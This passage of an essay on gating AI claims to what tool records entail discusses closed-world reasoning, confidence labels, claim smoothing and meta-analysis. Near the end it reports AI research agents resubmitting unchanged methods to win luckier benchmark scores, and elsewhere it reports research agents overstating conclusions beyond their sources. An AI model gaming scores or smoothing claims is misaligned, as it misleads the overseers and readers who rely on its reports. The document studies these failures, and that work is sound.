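The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, then asks why it should accept Z because of A, B and C. Achilles has to add D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

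Let A and B be the records of 120 and 108, and let Z be "sales fell". The designer can store a third record, "if sales were 120 and then 108, they fell", but the gate still has to infer the claim from the three records. At some point a program has to make an inference without looking up a record that permits it. Lean's kernel works this way, since its basic rules of inference are part of the program, not premises in the proof. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that Carroll's dialogue drew no replies in his lifetime, although philosophers now treat it as a classic.

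A gate can accept a kernel's deductions without also accepting the model's inferences. A valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a person can inspect the few rules that a kernel applies. But a model could infer "Demand is weakening" from two correct sales figures and still be wrong.

The gate's list of approved premises is a weaker point. If someone adds "when sales fall 10%, demand is weakening" to the list, the guess that demand is weakening becomes a deduction, and the gate will release it. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, observe that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise. Some premises are harmless, such as the premise that cats are animals, which is needed to get from a source describing a cat sitting on a mat to the answer that an animal sat there. Others require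 a decision, such as whether "revenue" in a question means the "total revenue" in a company's report. A gate with no background premises would block even the answer about the animal, so someone has to choose which premises to allow.

### "The search returned nothing"

If a tool searches for complaints from the second quarter and returns nothing, its output entails only that the search found none. Concluding that there were no complaints also requires assuming that the search was complete, and it may have missed customers who complained by phone or used the product's old name.

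*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes two conventions for missing data. The closed-world assumption treats whatever is missing from the database as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The paper's sample database lists Marie Curie only as a Polish citizen. A closed-world system correctly answers "no" when asked whether she was an Australian citizen, but it also answers "no" when asked whether she was a French citizen, which she was. An open-world system answers "unknown" to both questions because it can never infer "no" from missing data.

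A gate can release more conclusions if someone vouches that particular parts of the data are complete. A company can reasonably state that its database contains every order it accepted in the second quarter. The gate may then release "no one in Norway placed an order", though not "no one in Norway wanted the product". Software can also use a trusted total to calculate how complete a list is. In another of the survey's examples, Curie received 37 awards and the database lists 2, so the list is only about 5% complete.

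Some negative claims follow from a record combined with a general fact. Everyone has exactly one birthplace, so a record that Curie was born in Warsaw entails that she was not born in Paris. A less reliable method is to assume that any list with at least one entry is complete. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds, but it fails for Curie's citizenships, because the database includes her Polish citizenship but not her Russian and French ones.

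### A statistical program as the source

A designer who wants the gate to release "demand is probably weakening" can add a statistical program to the approved tools. Suppose the program compares this drop in sales with thousands of earlier ones at other companies and returns 0.7. The record of that output establishes only that the program returned 0.7. The claim "there is a 70% chance that demand is weakening" also requires that this drop resemble the earlier ones, and that demand was in fact weakening in about 70% of the past cases the program scored 0.7.

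The record can also include the program's past accuracy, but applying it to a new case is an induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student. Philosophers disagree about whether to conclude that Louise speaks both or only that she does with a probability of 0.96. The figure also depends on the choice of group. If the company sells toys, the figure for toy companies might be 0.4 instead of 0.7, and both could be correctly calculated.

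In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, a biologist marks 7 fish in a pond and releases them. The next day, 40% of a new catch have marks. If the 7 marked fish are also 40% of the whole pond, it holds 7 / 0.4 = 17.5 fish, and the true number is 18. The method assumes that marked fish are as easy to catch as the others. If they had learned to avoid the net, so that only 20% of the catch had marks, the same formula would give 35. A gate could correctly verify that division and still release an estimate almost twice the true number.

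Researchers have adapted this method to estimate how many entries are missing from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. The estimates approached the true number for 5 of the 8 categories they tested. A gate that released such estimates as facts would therefore have been wrong in some categories, even though each estimate had a valid tool record.

### Ten premises at 98%

A conclusion can be doubtful even if every step towards it is a valid deduction, because the premises may be wrong. If it needs ten independent premises, each 98% reliable, the chance that all ten are true is

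0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

With 35 such premises, the chance falls just below one half. An entailment gate would release the conclusion in both cases, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the records.

The chance that all ten premises are true depends on whether their errors are independent. If all ten come from one database that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, they are all true 98% of the time. However the errors are related, the chance is at least 80%, because each premise has a 2% risk of being false and the chance that at least one is false is therefore at most 20%. The conclusion may also be true even when a premise is false.

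A gate could store a reliability figure for each premise and show the combined figure. EG-VAR gives a conclusion the grade of its weakest premise, which would miss the risk that builds up as premises are added. A conclusion that depends on ten premises, each 98% reliable, would get the same grade as a conclusion that depends on one. For a 95% chance that all ten are true, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

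### Leaving the inference to the reader

A system can make more statements that pass the gate by reporting what a tool returned. "The forecasting program returned 0.7" is true even if demand is booming, and so is "the market report describes demand as weakening" if the report contains those words. The reader then has to decide whether to believe the program or the report.

This works well when the reader has information that the tools lack. A sales manager who remembers the empty warehouse in May can dismiss the 0.7 at once. It works badly for a patient who learns that a program returned 0.7 for a photograph of a mole but doesn't know how often the program is wrong or how common harmless moles are. It also works badly for a manager who gets 300 such reports a day.

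Many readers may not notice that they have a decision to make. Some philosophers think that we trust testimony by inference to the best explanation, because people who tell us something normally have good reason to believe it. A reader who infers this way will take "the program returned 0.7" as the assistant's own view that the chance is 70%.

People also disagree about what such numbers mean. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence scores. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

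### Do readers heed labels?

The main objection to labelled inference is that readers may ignore the label. Labelling would then do little more than let the AI make claims that the tool output doesn't support.

The benefit of a label depends on what readers do with it. Suppose 70% of a system's labelled inferences are right. If readers ignore the labels, releasing the inferences is worthwhile only if a wrong one does less harm than about 2.3 right ones do good (0.7 / 0.3). If the labels lead half the readers to check, and those readers catch every error without any extra effort, the limit doubles to about 4.7.

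Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels on 5,151 people, each of whom saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. Those who saw a label rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for answers marked low confidence. The labels were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so ignoring them did no harm here. But participants also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

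Labels can also discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another for each reasoning step, another for each word, and a control group saw none. Accuracy was 66% without scores and 62% to 65% with them, which was not a significant difference. The scores for reasoning steps were the closest to labelled inference. People who saw them opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web less. The scores came from the model, and such scores often show too little uncertainty when the answer is wrong, so more accurate ones might have helped more.

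Experts may notice a warning and still not act on it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that marks unsupported claims in a chatbot's answers about scientific papers. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited drafts written by a language model, using both this tool and an ordinary interface with citations. They trusted the model less with the marks (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale) but changed about as much of the draft. They had been asked to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the measure counted changed words, so it could not show whether they had corrected the right claims.

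Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, found a much larger effect with a prominent panel beside the text. It gave the number of verified claims, such as "5/5", and listed sources. Each of 81 participants rated three short passages from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual):

| Display | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
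| Panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

The panel was always right because the researchers set it by hand, and they tested it with a false passage on only one topic, matcha tea. Readers who follow a prominent panel would also follow it when it was wrong. When the researchers ran a real scoring system on 200 chatbot answers, it separated false answers from true ones barely better than chance (0.535, where 0.5 is chance).

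Readers learned more from this panel than they would from a labelled inference. "5/5 claims verified" strongly suggests that a passage is true, while "the model's own conclusion" doesn't indicate whether the conclusion is likely. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may take "unverified" to mean "untrue". If they do, labelling an inference can do as much harm as withholding it, because readers will reject good inferences along with bad ones.

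A citation next to the label may have the opposite effect. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), experiments have found that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support. Readers could therefore trust "demand is probably weakening" as much as "sales fell 10%" if both link to the same two sales figures. Sarkar and colleagues propose labels that name the kind of support, such as quotation, deduction, induction or dependence on an assumption. These labels would distinguish the two sentences, but the proposal does not include a test with readers.

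A label can also disappear before anyone reads it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article about library renovations through 100 retellings by a language model, each time telling it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran this chain 100 times. The name of the city always survived, but hedged wording had a half-life of one retelling. One hedge was a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", which could easily become a statement that it would. In a second experiment, cautiously worded texts about artificial sweeteners became more assertive as the model passed them on, and very assertive ones became less so. A system that passes claims between models could store the label in a separate field and have ordinary software copy it, so that the label does not depend on each model's wording.

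## Synthesis across many sources

A review of thirty drug trials may reach a conclusion that appears in none of the thirty papers. A gate that checks each sentence against its cited source will block that conclusion, even if it is sound. It will also let through an account that is false as a whole, as long as each sentence in it is true.

### False accounts made of true sentences

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked language models to write biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports both facts, so FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each one, gave the paragraph 100%. When annotators checked all the facts about each apparent person against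 one Wikipedia page, two models scored 8% to 16% lower.

A gate could prevent this mistake by giving each person an identifier and requiring every fact about "Hanley" to carry the same one. Misleading order is harder to detect. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this with MontageLie, a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each accurate summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in the shuffled order. In one accurate summary, Mike's violence comes before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The false version moves the outing to the start, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

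The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. The easiest stories reverse 80% to 90% of all pairs of events, and the hardest only 5% to 15%. The researchers measured how often a checking method rated an accurate summary above a false one, where 50% is chance:

| Method | Average result |
|---|---|
| FActScore, checking single facts | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, checking facts and their order | 65.3% |

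DoveScore, the researchers' own method, multiplies the share of events that are true by the share of event pairs in the right order. A story with only true events but 30% of its pairs reversed therefore gets 0.7 for its events. The weak result suggests that the small model DoveScore uses often failed to work out the order. Newer models may do better, and if the records include dates, ordinary software can compare them.

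An overall verdict can also go unchecked. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a procedure that compares each claim in a memo with company filings. The procedure marks an operating income of $4.5 billion as verified. But it treats the sentence calling the investment view of Home Depot "constructive" as a judgement with no single fact to check, and leaves it out of the error rate. A memo could therefore have no recorded errors and still give investors the wrong advice.

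### Measuring overstated conclusions

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often the conclusions of AI research reports go further than their sources. They call this smoothing. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their scoring takes five steps:

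1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, together with any hedges.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches every document the report cites for support. Another searches the same documents for limits, exceptions and contrary findings.
3. A model lists the topics on which the documents bear on the conclusion, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
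4. The model files each piece of evidence under its topic, so that findings for and against the same point are side by side.
5. GPT-5 acts as judge and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion fair. A conclusion that can stand as written gets a 1, and one that needs a caveat gets a 2. A 3 means something material has to change, such as the scope or the degree of certainty. A 4 requires a much narrower or mixed conclusion, and a 5 requires a different one. Scores of 3 or more count as material smoothing, and scores of 4 or more count as severe.

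They tested seven systems on questions from four datasets. The ranges below run from each system's lowest result on any dataset to its highest:

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% | 0.2–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
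| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% | 0–0.5% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Unknown |

Even in the best result, for Luna on one dataset, more than 22% of conclusions were materially smoothed. Some conclusions joined separate findings into a result that nobody had tested. For example, a Gemini report claimed that combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping "ensures" that a fake satellite signal cannot defeat a car's navigation. The sources showed that the combination helps but can fail or react late.

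Other conclusions extended a result beyond the experiment's conditions, or claimed certainty with phrases such as "definitively proves". When asked which of two approaches was more promising, systems tended to pick a winner and drop the qualifications. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly reports that, in another audit, research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions.

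### Citing pages without opening them

Luna worked mostly from search snippets, whose median length was 585 characters. In 45 of its 65 reports on the dataset with the most questions, it cited no page it had opened. As with shortened tool outputs, the limits on a claim may appear in a part of the page the model never read.

Opening more pages doesn't by itself explain the differences between systems. QUEST opened by far the largest share of its cited pages and still smoothed more than Luna. When QUEST visits a page, a second model returns only an extract relevant to its stated search goal, which may leave out contrary findings. The low figures for the two Claude models are also hard to interpret because their search tool returns page content in encrypted form. The researchers could count full-page fetches but could not tell how much text the models received from the search itself.

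Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited. They also told the models to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements and avoid joining findings into a stronger conclusion. These are the shares of conclusions that remained materially smoothed:

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
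| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The models achieved this while saying more. Across 61 questions, the number of Sonnet's conclusions scoring 1 or 2 rose from about 159 to 275, and Luna's rose from about 294 to 332. The reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, so readers had more to read.

### How far to trust the judge

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and GPT-5's score matched one researcher's 56% of the time. Most disagreements were by a single point, but that can decide whether a conclusion counts as materially smoothed. The same researcher agreed with GPT-5 on only 62% of the conclusions it had put in that category.

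Other models judged more harshly than the researcher, who gave Gemini's conclusions an average of 2.71, compared with 3.04 from GPT-5 and 4.42 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But all the judges ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order, with Luna smoothing least and Gemini most, so the ranking is better established than the percentages.

The method also looks for contrary evidence only in the documents the report cites. A system that cites ten favourable studies and omits ten unfavourable ones can therefore get a perfect score for its conclusion.

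### What a gate would lose by withholding these conclusions

Suppose a strict gate had withheld every conclusion that Sonnet 5 drew on the largest dataset. About 40% of those conclusions were fair (a score of 1 or 2) and 60% were materially smoothed, so the gate would break even if a smoothed conclusion did about 0.7 times as much harm as a fair one did good. For Luna, with 71% fair and 29% smoothed, a smoothed conclusion would have to do about 2.5 times as much harm. Some of the lost synthesis would therefore be overstatement, which readers are better off without.

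But a score of 3 means the main point holds once someone adds the missing qualification. Only 6% of Sonnet's conclusions scored 4 or 5, so withholding all the smoothed ones would also remove many useful points. The test with full documents suggests having the model read more and rewrite its conclusions can preserve much of that value. A strict gate still couldn't release the rewritten conclusions unless the sources entailed them.

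### Wikipedia's ban on original research

Wikipedia's human editors already work under a similar rule, the "no original research" policy, which forbids them to combine sources "to reach or imply a conclusion not explicitly stated by any source". The policy gives the example of an editor combining the United Nations' stated aim of maintaining international peace with the fact that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Joining the two facts with "but" implies that the UN has failed. Joining them with "and" and writing "only 160 wars" implies that it has done well. A gate that checked only the two facts would release both sentences, whereas Wikipedia's policy forbids both unless a reliable source has made the argument.

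The policy makes an exception for routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age. Editors must agree that the result is correct and meaningfully reflects the sources. They should not compare statistics from sources that use different methods. A calculator can show that one country's unemployment rate is two points above another's, but not whether the two countries count the unemployed in the same way.

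Read literally, the ban is stricter than an entailment gate because it also forbids conclusions that follow with certainty from two sources, like the answer about the two film directors. It does not apply to talk pages, where editors discuss what an article should contain. In this respect, it resembles a gate that checks only released text and lets the model speculate while it works.

Wikipedia editors can still report what a body of research shows if a reliable secondary source has published that interpretation. For a common drug, a review usually exists, and an AI system could likewise cite it and attribute the conclusion to it. This doesn't work when the question is new or when an important trial came out after the latest review. Editors can wait for the next review, but a patient may have to choose a treatment before it is published.

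### Five studies that disagree

This example uses five invented studies of a reading app. Each reports the difference in average score on the same 100-point test between pupils offered the app and pupils not offered it. The standard error indicates how far chance is likely to have shifted the result.

| Study | Random assignment | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | +8 | 4 |
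| B | No | +6 | 4 |
| C | Yes | +4 | 2 |
| D | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| E | Yes | −2 | 2 |

A strict system can report that three studies found higher scores with the app and two found lower ones. It can add that the differences range from +8 to −2 and that two of the three studies with random assignment found lower scores. If the records include the pupils' ages, it can also report that none of the studies tested the app on teenagers. A smoothed report might leave out any of these facts.

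The system can't say that the app probably makes little difference. A researcher might conclude this because D has the smallest standard error and used random assignment, while the pupils who got the app in A and B may have had keener parents. But if D's schools hardly ever opened the app, D provides little evidence about pupils who would use it. Even if all of these facts were on record, they wouldn't entail how much weight each study deserves.

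Reporting only the counts doesn't avoid the problem. Many readers will take "three of five studies found gains" as mild support for the app, which amounts to giving every study the same weight.

### A meta-analysis program as the source

Meta-analysis is a statistical method for combining the results of several studies. A program can do it with a stated formula, so its output can serve as a tool record. In the simplest version, the weight w of a study with standard error SE is

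w = 1 / SE²,

and the combined result is the sum of each difference times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. D has a weight of 1, C and E have 0.25 each, and A and B have 0.0625 each. D thus gets 62% of the total weight, and the combined result is +0.2 points.

This formula assumes that the app's true effect is the same in every study. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary and uses

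w = 1 / (SE² + τ²),

where τ² is the estimated variance of the true effect between studies. One standard method of estimation puts τ² at about 8.8 here. D's share of the weight falls to 30%, and the combined result rises to +1.8.

| Method | Combined result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| Same true effect | +0.2 | −1.3 to 1.8 |
| Random effects | +1.8 | −1.5 to 5.2 |
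| Same true effect, without A and B | −0.3 | −1.9 to 1.3 |
| Same true effect, without D | +2.2 | −0.3 to 4.7 |

A gate could release any row of this table as the output of a named method applied to named studies. To conclude that the app raises scores by 1.8 points, a reader must also accept the choice of studies and statistical model. A system that can run all five versions and cite only one can choose the version by its result and still have a valid record for it. Real analysts have similar freedom. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) notes that defensible analysis choices can produce substantially different effects, even with the same data and hypothesis.

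Researchers limit this freedom by writing a protocol before they see the results. It specifies which populations, treatments, comparisons and outcomes count, and how the analysis will combine them. A gate could require the program to follow an approved protocol, but someone still has to write it. In *MetaSyn*, a benchmark built from 422 published meta-analyses, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) found that inclusion criteria written by AI can differ considerably from those written by experts.

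### When the program is right and the studies differ

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a system in which language models search for studies, select them and extract the numbers, and a deterministic program combines the results. They used it to examine whether persuasive messages written by language models work better than messages from people or other controls. The system found 28 papers and ended up with 20 results from 8 studies.

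The combined effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of language models (95% interval 0.059 to 0.226). A published meta-analysis by human researchers on the same question had found 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier work on reanalysis. That tolerance is larger than either effect, and most readers would take 0.143 as a small advantage for language models and 0.020 as almost none.

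The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the choice of studies. AutoSynthesis included five of the seven studies in the human analysis and three others. One was too recent for the human analysis, and another was a preprint from a site the human team had not searched. The third measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them, and the lead author of the human analysis judged it irrelevant. A gate that reran the program would have confirmed 0.143 with this study included.

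Data extraction probably contributed too. For seven results that appeared in both analyses, the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.69, where perfect agreement would give 1. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested three older models on extracting data from medical trials. The models extracted mostly correct data but left out a lot of key information. Checking each extracted number against its paper would not reveal these omissions.

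Synthesis also requires judging how far to trust the combined result. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* recommends GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and notes that meta-analyses in anaesthesia rarely provide high-certainty evidence. A program can store a GRADE rating and display it beside the result, but a person or a model has to assign it.

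Models were not good at this kind of weighing in 2025. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on the studies behind 100 medical reviews. The models had to judge whether each treatment raised an outcome, lowered it, made no difference, or had an unclear effect. The best model agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of questions. Models did worse when the studies disagreed, and none showed the reviewers' scepticism towards weak studies. At that accuracy, a gate that withheld all of the best model's conclusions would do more good than harm only if a wrong conclusion did over 1.7 times as much harm as a right one did good. Newer models probably weigh evidence better, which would raise that ratio.

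## Judgement, forecasts and advice

Suppose a reviewer concludes that the reading app probably makes little difference to test scores. A school considering buying it still has to decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and whether it cares mainly about scores or about pupils enjoying reading. Judgement here means deciding what matters, how much weight to give it and what to do. An entailment gate withholds most judgements of this kind. How much is lost depends on whether a formula could do the same job and on how good the model's judgement is.

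### Why no record entails "cut prices"

Take the company whose sales fell from 120 to 108. Suppose these figures are in thousands of dollars, so the 1,080 orders in the second quarter brought in $100 each. Suppose also that each order costs $60 to fill. The company is thinking of lowering its price to $90.

At $100 it makes $40 on each order, or $43,200 a quarter. At $90 it would make $30, so it would need 43,200 / 30 = 1,440 orders to earn the same profit, a third more than it has now. A gate would release this arithmetic. Whether a third more orders would come in is a prediction, and even a perfect prediction doesn't settle what to do. Suppose orders would rise to 1,300:

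| | Price of $100 | Price of $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,080 | 1,300 |
| Sales | $108,000 | $117,000 |
| Profit | $43,200 | $39,000 |

A company that wants more profit next quarter should keep its price, while one that wants to win customers from a rival should probably cut it. The sales table doesn't show which goal the company has. The statement "at $90, profit falls unless orders reach 1,440" may be all that a manager who knows the market needs, but it is much less useful to an owner who has no idea how customers respond to prices.

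### Choosing what to look up and what to report

A gate can block a judgement only if the system states it. The system also uses judgement to choose which tools to call and which results to mention, and it can choose badly without writing a false sentence. If an assistant has 20 tool records and room for three in its summary, it can choose 1,140 different sets of three, and every resulting summary can be supported. One might report a fall in sales, a rise in returns and a rival's lower price. Another might report the same fall in sales, an identical fall last spring and record profits. Most readers of the first summary would consider a price cut.

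*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose and interpret experiments in AI research, and reports two growth rates from the same tests. Leading models have become twice as good every 3 months since December 2025 when judged by the computing time they need to match an expert, but only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, when judged by the quality of their final results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) mentions only the three-month figure and applies it to AI's ability to "self-direct research", although the benchmark gave the models their research problems.

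Reporting the best of many results can mislead too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small language models. Each winning score was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

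Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues treated that as cheating and excluded it, along with other violations, from their results. A gate would have found a genuine tool record behind every lucky score. To expose the problem, the record would have to include the number of attempts, or someone would have to retest the winner on new material. Chen and colleagues retested the winning methods on new material, and the methods still beat the untrained models on all ten faults.

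### Fixed formulas against experts

Psychologists have long compared expert judgement with simple formulas, and their results are the best reason to think that little is lost under a strict rule. Paul Meehl, the American psychologist most associated with this work, distinguished two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In the mechanical method, a formula combines the information, for example by adding points for each risk factor. The formula is a deterministic tool, so a gate could release its output.

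Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, looked at 136 studies and found that formulas almost always predicted as well as experts or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Neither had a clear advantage in the rest, roughly half.

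An expert in one of these studies would therefore usually have lost nothing by being limited to reporting the formula's prediction. But many decisions don't meet the conditions for this result. Whoever builds the formula needs many past cases with known outcomes to learn which factors matter and by how much. People also have to agree on what to predict. A formula can estimate that a prisoner has a 20% chance of reoffending within two years, but it can't determine whether that is low enough for release.

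The formula also replaces only the last step of the expert's work, combining the data. Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the data that either method may combine, and these ratings are themselves judgements. Even if a gate accepts only tool outputs, a person still has to interview the prisoner and enter the rating.

### Decisions without a track record

Meehl gave a well-known example of when to overrule a formula. The formula predicts with 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs were too rare in the past data for the formula to include them. The 90% clearly no longer applies, but a gate that checks only for a supporting tool output would still release the forecast with a valid record.

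Experts who can make such exceptions may make too many. In the studies that Grove and colleagues combined, this freedom evidently gave experts no general advantage. The argument for judgement is stronger when the whole situation is new, as in the first weeks of an unknown disease. A hospital then has no data to fit a formula to, and a doctor who reasons from similar diseases may be the best guide available.

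One-off decisions also make it hard to establish whose advice deserves trust. Measuring an adviser's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points either way, when it is near 50%, takes roughly

(1.96 / 2)² / 0.1² ≈ 96

decisions with known results. A company that merges with another every five years would need 480 years to collect them. It could use other companies' mergers instead, but then someone has to judge which of them were similar enough.

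Forecasts about new technology have this weakness even when a program calculates them. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a program for forecasting AI progress. Its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of runaway progress through better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. The new figures depend on the assumptions that eight research tasks represent the work of leading AI companies and that a trend less than a year old will continue. Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive.

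Better prediction also doesn't resolve conflicts of values. Two doctors may agree on how much a drug will relieve pain and how tired it will make the patient, yet give opposite advice because they weigh those effects differently. A database cannot show which of them is right.

### How good is the advice that a gate withholds?

If an AI's advice is bad, little is lost by forbidding it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a judgement that no program can check, namely which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A language model wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher with strong confidence had placed the two proposals at least two points apart.

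Claude Fable 5, the best model, preferred the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first, agreed with that researcher an estimated 77% of the time. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although those two were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be 10 points too high or too low, so the order of the models means little.

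The value of 60% accuracy depends on who gets the advice. Someone who would otherwise toss a coin makes ten more good choices in every hundred by following the model. An experienced researcher who follows it instead of choosing alone makes about 17 fewer.

Some of the models' errors came from the way the test presented the proposals. Swapping their order changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, an inconsistency that a fixed formula avoids. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they had been written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Better prompts might therefore recover some accuracy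 without a better model.

The human score of 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before discussion, and without any selection for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong also objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion. For most pairs, there may have been no settled expert view for a model to match.

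Hall and Myers met the same difficulty in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat his more often than not. Most models still chose questions that the graders found less valuable than Snyder's, though the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of questions. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person asked it, in which case a more capable model might never close the gap.

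Waiting to see what researchers do next is one way to judge research ideas without relying entirely on graders. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026, which is partly a test of forecasting. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. A mismatch alone proves little, because researchers can overlook good ideas, but when experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI ideas that no human paper shared got the lowest ratings.

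### Research with a measurable goal

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and a program can score the result. In TasteVal, the model proposes experiments and interprets their results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same work with the same coding agent, and compared the model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

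Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage. They paid 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a training method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. But unlike the researchers, the agents could test and revise their methods, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents did no better when given a researcher's idea to start from.

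A gate on released text would have done little harm in either study. The agents could still have tried whatever seemed promising and released the measured scores. People had already made the main judgements by choosing the faults and the benchmarks. Those choices mattered because agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that did not carry over to other tests. The gate would have let the agents report that a method raised the score on four deception benchmarks, but not that the model was now honest.

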